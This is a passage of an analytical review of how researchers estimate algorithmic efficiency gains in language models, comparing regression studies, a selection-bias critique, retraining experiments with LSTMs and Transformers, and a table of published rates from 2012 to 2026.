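The ranges for direct observation and the average of the families show the spread between individual results, while the other ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The slope for the ordinary regression is calculated from its reported rate and its yearly gain of 0.37 units.

Most of the disagreement comes from k. Suppose the most capable models improve by 0.55 units a year and their compute grows 4.5-fold. With k = 0.20, the extra compute accounts for 0.30 of the 0.55 units and better methods account for 0.25. Converting 0.25 units back into compute gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.25/0.20), or 3.5-fold a year. With k = 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18 units and methods for 0.37, and the gain is 22-fold a year. A lower k raises the estimate both because more of the improvement is attributed to methods and because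 each unit of improvement corresponds to more compute.

Ho and colleagues don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 models give such a low slope. They suspect that this estimate is less reliable but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the table's family estimates would all be about 4 to 5 times a year. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a number on which everything else depends, and the central estimate of 6 is an average of family estimates that differ by a factor of five.

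The result depends less on which models count as the most advanced. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability, the rate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold a year. Including distilled models and adding a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to the average lowered it to 5-fold.

Ho and colleagues' direct observations gave very different efficiency gains for neighbouring bands of capability, with 3 times a year for the band from 0.9 to 1.2 units and 400 times a year for the band from 1.2 to 1.5. They also held compute roughly fixed and found a median capability improvement of 0.4 units a year. With the average k, that improvement is equivalent to using about 11 times the compute, close to the median of 10 from the bands.

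Every row of the table that uses k also assumes that k stays the same as methods improve, which means a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and say the true rate could be higher at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain much of the measured progress. The assumption also enters economic models. Cunningham and colleagues use the relation between capability and compute to estimate how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and they call for efficiency measurements at several scales to separate the effect of algorithms from the effect of compute.

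### Why compute and time are hard to tell apart

A regression can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute only if the two vary independently. In AI they mostly haven't, since developers have used more compute and better methods nearly every year.

In the extreme case, every model released in a given year would use the same compute, and that amount would grow 4.5-fold a year. Capability would then rise by 0.55 units a year if k was 0.20 and methods added 0.25 units, or if k was 0.12 and methods added 0.37. Both explanations would fit every data point equally well, so no amount of such data could show whether algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold or 22-fold a year.

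Real data are better than that because some models use unusually much or little compute for their year. A small model released late shows what new methods achieve without much compute, and a large model released early shows what compute achieves with old methods. In the discussion of Epoch AI's study of image classifiers, a reply confirms that such models make it possible to separate the effects of algorithms and scale, and says that more of them would help substantially. The reply adds that techniques for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale. Researchers also have little incentive to develop methods that work especially well with little compute, so small models may not show the best results possible with that year's knowledge.

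The estimates in the table vary widely with the method used to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Fitting a single slope to all the models without accounting for release date gives k = 0.22. Some of the apparent benefit of compute comes from the better algorithms in later, larger models, so Ho and colleagues expect this slope to be too high and the resulting rate of 2.7 to be too low. Ordinary regression accounts for the date and gives a slope of about 0.12 and a rate of 20. Ho and colleagues place limited trust in this result because it is hard to separate the effects of compute and time. Estimating k within families avoids some of this difficulty, because all the models in a family use the same methods, but it leaves very few models to work with.

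The same difficulty makes it hard to say how much of past progress came from algorithms. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues calculated how much each factor contributed to lower perplexity, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. Compute probably contributed more than algorithms, but the range is too wide to say by how much.

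### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

The regression uses models with unusually high or low compute for their year to separate the effect of algorithms from that of scale, which works only if those models' algorithms are typical. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that they probably aren't. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, so it treats a university group's methods as equal to Anthropic's. In reality, quality varies, and developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments. If algorithmic quality and compute are correlated among models of the same year, the regression misestimates the effect of compute.

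Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and everyone's algorithms become three times as efficient each year. One developer trains a small model every year, and another trains a model with 100 times as much compute. If their algorithms are equally good, the larger model scores 20 points higher. An analyst who compares the two correctly concludes that ten times the compute adds 10 points.

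Now suppose the larger developer's algorithms are also ten times as efficient. Its effective compute is 1,000 times as large, and its model scores 30 points more. The analyst can't observe the difference in algorithms, attributes all 30 points to compute, and concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. A year later, both developers train again with the same compute and better algorithms, and both scores rise by 4.8 points. That improvement is equivalent to using three times the compute, but the analyst, assuming 15 points per tenfold increase, estimates only 2.1 times.

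So if better laboratories also train larger models, the estimated efficiency rate is too low. The analyst overrates compute and therefore undervalues the improvement from algorithms. If better laboratories train smaller models, the error goes the other way:

| Larger developer's algorithms | Points credited to ten times the compute | Measured rate, constant compute | Measured rate, compute growing 4 times a year |
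|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as efficient | 15 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Equally efficient | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| One tenth as efficient | 5 | 9 | 36 |

The true rate is a factor of 3 per year in every row. The errors are larger in the last column because the analyst also misjudges how much of the yearly improvement came from growth in compute.

Whitfill proves the direction of the bias for a simplified equation with data as the only input, but finds it hard to say which direction applies in practice. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both depend on good engineering. But a company with much better algorithms might be able to release the leading product without a very large training run, so it would have less reason to pay for one.

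To see how large the bias could be, he simulated results using the actual dataset sizes and release years from the 2024 study. He set the true growth rate of efficiency to 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and algorithmic quality. The regression's average estimate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These numbers depend on how much quality varies between developers, which he had to assume, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

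Whitfill also offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, and so are free of this bias, put the data exponent β at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so his first estimate is that the study overstates progress by a factor of about nine.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not to the yearly multiple. A gain of 3 times a year would become 1.13 times a year (the ninth root of 3), and efficiency would double about every six years instead of every eight months. If that were right, algorithms would have contributed very little to past progress.

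However, the correction can't be right as it stands. In Whitfill's simplified equation, the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss is the sum of a part from more data and a part from better algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 2024 study's coefficients give a total fall of about 0.07 a year. With an exponent of 0.37, the extra data alone would have lowered the logarithm by 0.34 a year, nearly five times the total, so algorithms would have had to get worse every year. The same contradiction arises for any growth in data above about 12% a year, so something other than selection bias must explain much of the gap between the exponents.

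Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and think the range of models in their data is the likely reason. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in much of that range a scaling law with large exponents looks much like one with small exponents. They considered whether leaving out E had lowered their exponents, but adding it back made little difference. Whitfill accepts that the two sets of results could differ for many reasons besides selection and calls his calculation a first pass.

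Replying in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho concedes the main point, that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is clearly false, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency improves severalfold a year, because different methods all point to fast progress, including a later statistical fit by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker with a central estimate of threefold a year. His best guess is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

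The agreement between estimation methods is weaker support than it seems, because almost all of them use public records of finished models. Whitfill says his objection applies to nearly any estimate from such records. If developers with better methods systematically choose smaller or larger training runs, several estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

A regression can remove part of the bias by accounting for differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. The regression has a term for compute, one for each of three release periods, and one for each major developer or group of smaller ones. The period terms capture progress that all developers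 share.

Efficiency differs greatly between developers. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varies within companies. After allowing for developer and release period, models near the top of the distribution were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. The 2024 equation's assumption of equal quality is therefore far from true. However, some of the apparent advantage may come from distillation, because the compute figures exclude any teacher model's compute.

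Shared progress between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, was a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 per year. If lasting differences between developers had inflated the earlier estimates ninefold, allowing for them should have brought the yearly factor close to 1. A factor of 3.5 on recent models is evidence against a correction of that size, although MMLU-Pro scores also reflect later stages of training that the 2024 study left out.

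The method of Mertens and colleagues doesn't remove all of the bias. A term for each developer captures its average quality over the whole period, but not its choice to give more compute to its best recipe and less to the others. That choice could matter a great deal, given the 41-fold spread inside companies. Across companies, those with smaller models appeared to be more efficient, which would make estimates without developer terms too high, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

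Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. An analyst could look for events that changed how much compute developers used without affecting their algorithms, perhaps a delay in chip deliveries. The literature discussed here contains no such estimate for language models. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment in which they train models with both old and new methods and choose how much compute each method gets.

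## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported a small-scale experiment of the kind Whitfill suggests. They wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. They trained every model themselves, on the same web text and with the same tuning procedure, so that differences in developer skill or data quality couldn't be mistaken for a better algorithm.

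### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, which remove one improvement from a modern model to measure how much worse the model performs. They used a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and replaced one component at a time with its older version. For each version, they retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

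| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | represents the position of each token | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each step to normalization before it | keeps the numbers in a layer within a stable range | 1.87 |
| Inverse square-root to cosine schedule | lowers the learning rate as training goes on | under 1.05 |
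| SGD to AdamW | updates the parameters | 1.67 |

No single change doubles efficiency, and the changes together yield less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older versions of the first four components. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro version when they measured it. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can draw directly on any earlier token. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9.

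Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of each generation suit one another. An old component may perform worse in a modern setup than in its original one, so swapping only that component exaggerates how much its type has improved. The size of the overlap is uncertain, however. The measured figures come from curves fitted to many runs, whereas individual training runs give gains of 2.7 over the Retro Transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM, which are still below the products but by different margins.

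Multiplying published gains together is therefore likely to overestimate the total. Gundlach and colleagues do this to estimate the total gain for small models. They multiply their 7.9 by rough figures from other studies, including 2 for mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks), 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76. Overlap between the gains would make the true figure smaller, and even a gain of 76 would leave a factor of 290 unexplained.

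### Why two scaling laws can make the gain grow

The missing gain could come from methods that help more in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern and Retro Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Each model trained on up to 40 tokens per parameter. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the Transformers and 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. They then fitted a power law to the best results of each design above 10¹⁶ FLOP:

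L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

With different exponents, the compute-equivalent gain is itself a power of compute. Suppose the old method has coefficient A₁ and exponent a, and the new one has A₂ and b. They reach the same loss when

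A₁ × C₁^(−a) = A₂ × C₂^(−b).

Solving for the old method's compute gives C₁ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a) × C₂^(b/a). Dividing by C₂ gives the gain:

gain = K × C₂^(b/a − 1), where K = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C₂ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the power is b/a − 1 = 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

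The small runs show this growth directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, a 3.7-fold increase in the ratio. On the fitted curve, the Transformer's compute rises about 27-fold between those losses, and 27 raised to the power 0.39 is 3.6, close to the measured increase.

Neither the choice between SGD and AdamW nor the four changes made since 2017 affected the exponent much, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from these changes as constant across scales.

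### The extrapolation to 2023

They next extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithm of the total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | extrapolated from small runs |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% | calculated from a published scaling law |
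| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% | about 2 from other studies, the rest measured |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

The rebalancing is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier advice wastes if the Chinchilla law is correct. As scale increases, the waste shrinks at first and then grows, reaching a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. They get 352 by dividing the Transformer's extrapolated gain, about 1,300, by this 3.7. They don't know how many developers followed the earlier advice, but this affects only how the gain is divided, not the total. If nobody had followed it, the Transformer would account for all 1,300.

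A total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the eleven years from 2012 averages about 2.1 times a year. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and better tokenizers as too uncertain, but the rough factors they found in other studies, 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenizers, would nearly close the gap. Most of the gain falls in the last six of the eleven years because the Transformer arrived in 2017.

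Earlier versions of the paper reported larger totals. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses the first version and gives a gain of over 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. The 20,000 applies to runs of around 10²³ FLOP, and MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, used 2 × 10²³ FLOP for the models of 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives a gain of 6,930 times by 2023, which is also 2.23 times a year over eleven years. The first version's later end point therefore accounts for the difference of about threefold between the two totals.

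The estimates of 6,930 and 3,360 cover the same years, so the fall is not due to a change in period. The current version trains the LSTM on batches of 128 sequences, up from 64. The measured gain at small scale rose from 6.3 to 7.9 while the extrapolated gain fell, which suggests that the new lines start further apart but separate more slowly as scale increases. The yearly rate barely changed, because halving an eleven-year total lowers the yearly factor by only about 6%.

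### How far the lines can be extended

The largest Transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls an extrapolation this large heroic and adds that the relationship between gains and scale may change as scale increases.

The extrapolation is much longer for the LSTM. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 Transformer that had 1,300 times its efficiency. That is eight orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM in the experiment used, and the fitted slope is based on runs spanning roughly one order of magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP.

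Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slope matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. If the altered line still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. If they keep the coefficient A fixed instead, the total gain ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first test is more informative because the second also moves the line away from the measured losses.

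But the 25% is an arbitrary allowance, and the true error could be larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite another set of experiments in which the Transformer's exponent ranged from 0.092 to 0.106. With 0.106, the gap to their LSTM would be 50% wider. The margin of error on their own fit is about 0.001, but it covers scatter around the line, not error from poor tuning or an unusual dataset. Changing the unavoidable loss from 1.9 to anything between 1.6 and 2.2 had a much smaller effect.

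The most serious worry is tuning, which probably favors the Transformer and makes its advantage over the LSTM look larger than it is. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. They used a single-layer LSTM because it beat a two-layer version at every size they tried, but it is unknown whether one layer would still be best in a model many thousands of times larger.

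An estimate at a scale that real training runs reach also suggests that the fitted lines for LSTMs and Transformers may separate too fast. Gundlach and colleagues cite Sanderson and colleagues' estimate that moving from LSTMs to Transformers was equivalent to multiplying compute by 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fitted lines give a factor of more than 100 at that scale, which is only two orders of magnitude beyond the experiment.

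Another choice lowers the total. The extrapolation treats the modern Transformer's exponent (0.093) as equal to the Retro version's (0.089). If the two lines were used as fitted, the changes made since 2017 would be equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute at the 2023 scale, twice the value used, and the total would rise to about 6,500.

Other researchers' results are mixed. Work on speech recognition that Gundlach and colleagues cite also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several studies found that slopes hardly change between designs. The Transformer's advantage seems to have grown with compute over the tested range. Its size by 2023 is still a guess, and a factor of several hundred is as plausible as one of several tens of thousands.

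### When the rate depends on the reference algorithm

If a gain grows with compute, an efficiency rate can keep rising after invention stops. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are built the same way but trained with increasing compute. They set compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year, the rate for notable models.

The gain of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. (The rounded exponents give 73%, since 4.1 raised to the power 0.39 is 1.73.) If the first model is as good as an LSTM with 1,000 times its compute, a model from a year later is as good as an LSTM with 1,630 times its compute, and after five years the multiple is about 11,500. The gain over a dense Transformer, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, stays at a factor of 2 throughout.

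Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much compute the Transformer saves a developer who would otherwise still be using LSTMs. That saving grows with scale because LSTMs use additional compute less efficiently. The second measures how much methods improved during those five years, which is zero by construction. Forecasters need the second rate to estimate what researchers will add to today's methods. The 63% rate is useful only as long as compute keeps growing, and it can't simply be multiplied by the efficiency of current methods.

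Forethought treats the importance of scale-dependent methods as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress can't be used to infer future progress. The evidence does seem weak, because the next large gain might also depend on scale. But that gain would have to come from a new method or from further growth in compute, and we can't tell from a fitted rate which to expect.

The same reasoning may explain some of the growth that Ho and colleagues measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over those years, the essay argues, the statistical method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

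A commenter doubted that the method would behave this way. The data after 2018 include many models of different dates and sizes, so if later models did no better with the same compute, a regression should find no progress. This objection is sound for a dataset of only Transformers, but the dataset of Ho and colleagues begins in 2012, and their chosen equation gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents. If that shared slope is too shallow for Transformers, the regression would attribute some of the benefit of scale to release date. How much is unclear, and it is hard to check because date and compute are strongly correlated.

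Scale dependence also means that small developers have gained less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as low as 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. A method that will matter at 10²⁵ FLOP may look mediocre in a small-scale test, or do worse than the existing method, so a limit on compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

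### Varying the data as well as the model

All these experiments used one dataset, so they can't measure the gain from better training text. Epoch AI suspects that data matters more, and supports this by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, at the end of 2024. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the two would differ by a factor of a million, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Developers have also paid heavily for training data aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

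Comparing Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3 illustrates the argument. The two have very similar architectures and training set-ups, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Its training text includes large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. On this view, some of the measured progress resembles the effect of coaching for an exam. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts, but benchmarks don't cover them. The comparison is not conclusive, because Qwen3 also trained on more text and the developers did not publish everything they did.

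Epoch AI isn't fully convinced that better data explains the measured rates of progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and machine-written text and still found very fast progress. But in the year before Epoch's article, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can, since their gains only appear when compute rises.

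A grid experiment published in September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in their discussion of data, combined old and new model designs with old and new data at fixed compute and small scale. It used one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb consists of useful pages that a trained classifier picked from a scrape of the whole web.

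They trained combinations of these with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text at each budget. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would favour whichever collection was most similar to that text.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
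|---|---|---|
| Model recipe alone | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Data alone | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both together, as measured | about 15 | 1.57 |

The gain from data was thus about three times the gain from the recipes. The experimenters also concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, but the last two rows are hard to reconcile with that. If the compute gains were independent, they would multiply to 44. The measured joint gain is a third of that and only slightly larger than the gain from data alone.

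Random error doesn't easily explain the difference. The reported intervals cover one standard deviation. Over six years, the lower ends are gains of about 2.8 times for the recipes and 9.3 times for data, which multiply to about 26 times. That is still above the upper end for the joint gain, which is about 20 times.

The evidence that the recipe and data effects are independent comes from a separate calculation. The experimenters trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted each benchmark score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the data. This sum explained 88% of the variation in scores. If scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination, then adding effects on the score would mean multiplying gains in compute, and the joint gain would have to be close to 44.

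So at least one of those conditions must fail. The large effect of data could account for most of the 88%, while the remaining 12% could include an overlap between the newest recipes and the newest data, the combination that determines the joint gain. The curves may also bend. Measuring a 15-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP requires reading the new combination's score at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, where small models may still be close to guessing on multiple-choice questions. Each combination in the grid had only one training run, so individual scores are quite noisy.

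The result still supports the weaker claim that a newer recipe doesn't need a particular dataset to be useful, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two gains. The comparison of 12.0 with 3.7 also depends on which change comes first. Because the joint gain is 15, new data adds a factor of 12 if it comes first and about 4 if it comes after the new recipe. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, a factor of 2.7 between predicted and measured gains, so overlap is probably common.

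The grid may also favour data because its models are small, and useless text does more harm when a model has little capacity to spare. The largest models need so much text that heavy filtering would make them train on the same pages many times, so a bigger, less selective collection can work better. Many recipe changes are meant to keep very large runs from failing or to help with long texts, and neither benefit appears at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two largest influences the grid left out would be machine-written text and new data from human experts.

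Even within the grid, newer datasets didn't always give better scores. The Pile, which added scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, gave worse scores than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks test ordinary English prose. Benchmarks in programming or mathematics might have ranked the datasets quite differently, which would have changed the yearly rate of 1.57.

### What else could make up the total

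*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on these ablations to estimate that, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance between model size and data, changes to the learning algorithm have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate combines a gain of roughly 3x from mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5x from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x from newer tricks they didn't test. The essay gives no figure for methods for handling long texts, although it describes them as very important.

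The essay puts work on running chips efficiently in a separate group, because no chip can do useful work more than 100% of the time. It uses this ceiling to question a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms now improve about fourfold a year, which would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. The author suspects double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Calling this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and then multiplying by the number of new chips counts the same improvement twice.

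Commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and may have thought earlier progress was slower. The author accepted the correction to the wording but doubted that progress was much slower in 2020, when easier improvements were still available. One reply listed published figures for chip use in large training runs, which rose from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in 2024. These figures support the view that work on chip use mostly keeps pace with larger clusters and adds little to a yearly rate.

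The same commenter objected more strongly to the reliance on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested about six innovations while the field had produced over 40. The list, drawn from DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's recent models, included new optimizers, new forms of attention and finer-grained mixtures of experts. One of the paper's authors replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023, before most of these appeared. This resolves the objection to the study, but it also means that the experiment can't support a low rate for the years since, and that the factor of 2 the essay allows for everything else is only a guess.

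The experiments also leave out improvements made after pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason before answering was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it makes each answer more expensive. A commenter on the essay argued that such changes belong in the efficiency rate because they let a small model match a larger one. Whether to count them depends on the forecast, and they matter when predicting when a capability will arrive. Their absence is one reason the experimental rates of 1.57 and 2.1 times a year are so far below Epoch AI's best guess of ten.

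The dispute over data also came up in the replies, where a commenter compared three families of finished models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two public families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, despite using the older balance between model size and data. The commenter saw nothing in the published methods to explain the advantage and took this as a sign of large gains that ablations miss. The essay's author replied that Gopher's training collection held about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, because the families differ in both data and methods, and nobody has retrained Gopher's design on the public text.

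## Whether the rate has been constant from 2012 to 2026

The published estimates cover different years, so some of their disagreement could reflect real change over time. They also use different methods and measure different things, which makes any change hard to see. The table lists the estimates for training, roughly in order of period. One row comes from Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool that quotes Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image classifiers as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

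| Estimate | Period | Models | Output measured | Method | Times a year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | image classifiers | AlexNet's accuracy | least compute, retrained | 1.7 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | up to 2022 | image classifiers | accuracy | statistical fit | 2.5 | 1.8–6.0 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | language models | text prediction | statistical fit | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3; later 1.5–64 (95%) |
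| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | small language models | text prediction | retraining, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 (slope test) |
| Grid of recipes and data | 2019–2025 | small language models | ten benchmarks | retraining | 1.6 | none per year |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2019–2026 | GPT-2 and nanochat | 22 tests | cost, less hardware and chip use | 1.7 | a guess |
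| Epoch AI, case study | 2020–2025 | GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | equal compute | 2–5 | none |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 809 language models | MMLU-Pro | regression with developer terms | 3.5 | none given here |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | up to 2025 | language models | capability | statistical fit | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | language models | combined benchmarks | slope within model families | 6 | 1–50 |
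| Same data, other methods | up to 2025 | language models | combined benchmarks | regressions, least compute | 2.7–20 | 1.1–400 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | language models | Intelligence Index | least compute | 16 (median) | 2–200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
| Amodei | 2025 | language models | unspecified | informal guess | 4 | none |
| Anthropic's safety policy | undated | post-training only | unspecified | informal guess | 3 | none |
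| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | early 2026 | all training stages | capability | judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Later periods tend to have higher rates, but a change of method can produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues estimated rates between 2.7 and 20 times a year using a single collection of models. Time can't explain that sevenfold spread, which is larger than the gap between most early and late estimates.

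The rise is much smaller among studies with similar methods. Statistical fits gave 2.5 for image classifiers, 2.7 for language models up to 2023, and between 3 and 6 for newer language models. Retraining experiments gave 2.1 for a period ending in 2023 and 1.6 for one ending in 2025.

The least-compute method shows a bigger difference. In the 2024 study of language models, the compute needed to match three reference models halved every 5.9 to 14.9 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 to 4.1 a year. MIRI's median for 2023 to 2025 is a factor of 16 a year. But the older trends track text prediction before any post-training, while MIRI's track test scores after post-training and include distilled models. MIRI's tests are also harder, and Epoch AI points out that a harder threshold makes algorithms appear to explain more of the progress, because early models might have needed enormous amounts of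 compute to reach it.

### Comparing periods with the same method

Very few studies compare two periods while keeping the method fixed. The most direct test is in the 2024 study, where Ho and colleagues let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Efficiency grew faster after the cutoff in all five cases, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one. The five results also rely on mostly the same models, so their agreement adds little evidence of a speed-up.

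The Transformer's introduction in 2017 is an obvious candidate for the break. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to non-Transformer models alone and got a doubling time of 8.8 months, close to the result for all models. However, the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative doubling time means that efficiency was falling. There are too few of these models to tell whether progress outside the Transformer was steady.

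The retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues imply that progress was much less steady. They attribute 88% of the logarithm of the total gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, both from 2017 or later. Even if all the other gains came before 2017, efficiency at the 2023 scale would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year from 2012 to 2017 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. The average of 2.1 would describe neither period. These figures depend on the long extrapolation from small models, but they show how an eleven-year average can hide one very large invention.

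Algorithmic progress also accounts for a falling share of total progress. Ho and colleagues calculate that better efficiency supplied 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. The share could fall even if the efficiency rate stayed the same, because developers increased compute much faster in the later period.

For recent models, the only comparable check comes from the discussion of MIRI's analysis. Starting the data in July 2024 instead of March 2023, to exclude older models with doubtful test scores, raised the median only from 1.21 to 1.22 orders of magnitude a year. This is weak evidence of a steady rate, because eight of the twelve lines already began in July 2024 or later and the check could change only the other four.

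### Signs of acceleration since 2024

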